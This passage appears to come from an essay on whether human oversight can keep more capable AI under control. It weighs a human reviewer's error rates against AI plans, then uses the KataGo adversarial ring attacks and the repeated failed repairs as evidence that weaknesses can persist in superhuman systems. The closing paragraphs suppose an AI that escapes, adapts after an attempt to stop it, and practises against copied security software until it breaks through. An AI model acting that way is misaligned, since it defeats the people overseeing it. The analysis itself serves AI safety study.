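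But if delaying a safe plan costs $1,000 and a dangerous plan does $1 million of damage, her review prevents $4 million of damage and costs $198,000. She is worth having as long as a dangerous plan costs at least 50 times as much as a delay. Anyone who counted only correct answers would have replaced her. The best reply to the results on human-AI teams is that some mistakes do far more damage than others, and it applies to cases like the Golem Problem, in which a brilliant system overlooks something any adult would notice.

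The reply supports having a check, but it doesn't show that the check is enough to keep humans in control. Six of the ten dangerous plans still get through. If even one could be catastrophic, the reviewer has to stop all ten, and her chance of doing that is only about 1 in 10,000 (0.4¹⁰), assuming her mistakes are independent.

The reviewer has a 99% chance of stopping at least one dangerous plan, which would be enough if people then shut the system down and investigated. But only 4 of the 202 plans she stops are dangerous. Someone has to identify those 4, or people will have to treat every alarm as an emergency. A company that loses money on each false alarm will be tempted to dismiss her long before that.

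If AI's abilities stay uneven, Toner expects teams of people and AI to stay useful for quite a long time, because people can compensate for AI's weaknesses. She sees this as a good sign for methods that use some AI systems to monitor and constrain others. That seems right where the weaknesses are known. AI monitors could examine everything and refer a few cases to people to judge, though people would then depend on the monitors to choose those cases.

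### A blind spot in Go

People have beaten superhuman AI in at least one case. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* reports that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against the program KataGo with no computer help during play. KataGo is stronger than AlphaGo, which defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

The winning strategy exploits a mistake KataGo makes with groups of stones that form a ring. The attacker gets KataGo to build such a ring and then slowly surrounds it. Any decent amateur would see the danger, but KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it.

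Another program had discovered this strategy by playing more than a million games against KataGo, according to Mezha.Media. That program was not good at Go in general. *Human games*, a page of games published by the researchers, includes two in which a Go novice beat it. KataGo would have easily beaten the novice, so the three could not be ranked from weakest to strongest.

KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by training the program on ring positions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the original attack then stopped working, but a retrained attacker could win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested further repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table also shows how much KataGo searched for each move, because the attacks work less well when it searches more. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 search steps.

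| Version of KataGo | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022, before the repair | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, after training on rings | Original ring attack | 600 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Special version after nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring attack | 512 | 81% |

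The special version had learned to beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. But Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defence, and it won most of its games at 512 search steps. They also built a Go program around a different kind of neural network, but ring attacks beat that too. A human expert could copy the attacks on the repaired versions of KataGo.

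The Go case is the best evidence that a weakness can survive long after a system becomes superhuman, even when its developers know about it and try to remove it. A system that is far better than people on average can still lose to them in carefully chosen situations. Go should have been an easy place to fix such a weakness, since an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves. The case therefore gives some support to the permanence premise, at least for programs up to 2024.

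The KataGo example gives less support to the idea that human strengths can keep more capable AI under control. People can easily understand rings of stones, but it took software to discover that KataGo, a Go program, couldn't. Pelrine's contribution was to learn the strategy and apply it. People who wanted to use a similar weakness against a dangerous AI would probably need other AI systems to find it. The weakness would also have to matter for control, and a system that misjudges rings of stones may have no trouble with computer security.

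The attacking program also trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its defeats, and it could lose any number of times. If each attempt had a one in a million chance of exposing a fatal weakness, a million attempts would give a 63% chance of finding it, but ten would give only a 1 in 100,000 chance. In a conflict with people over control, an AI system might change its behaviour after the first attempt, and people might not survive a serious defeat to try again.

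Before a system is released, however, developers have the same advantage that the attacking program had. They can freeze a copy of the system, test it a million times and record every way they find to make it fail. This advantage weakens if the system escapes, because the system can then change while people's defences stay the same. It could even copy a company's security software and practise against the copy until it found a way through.
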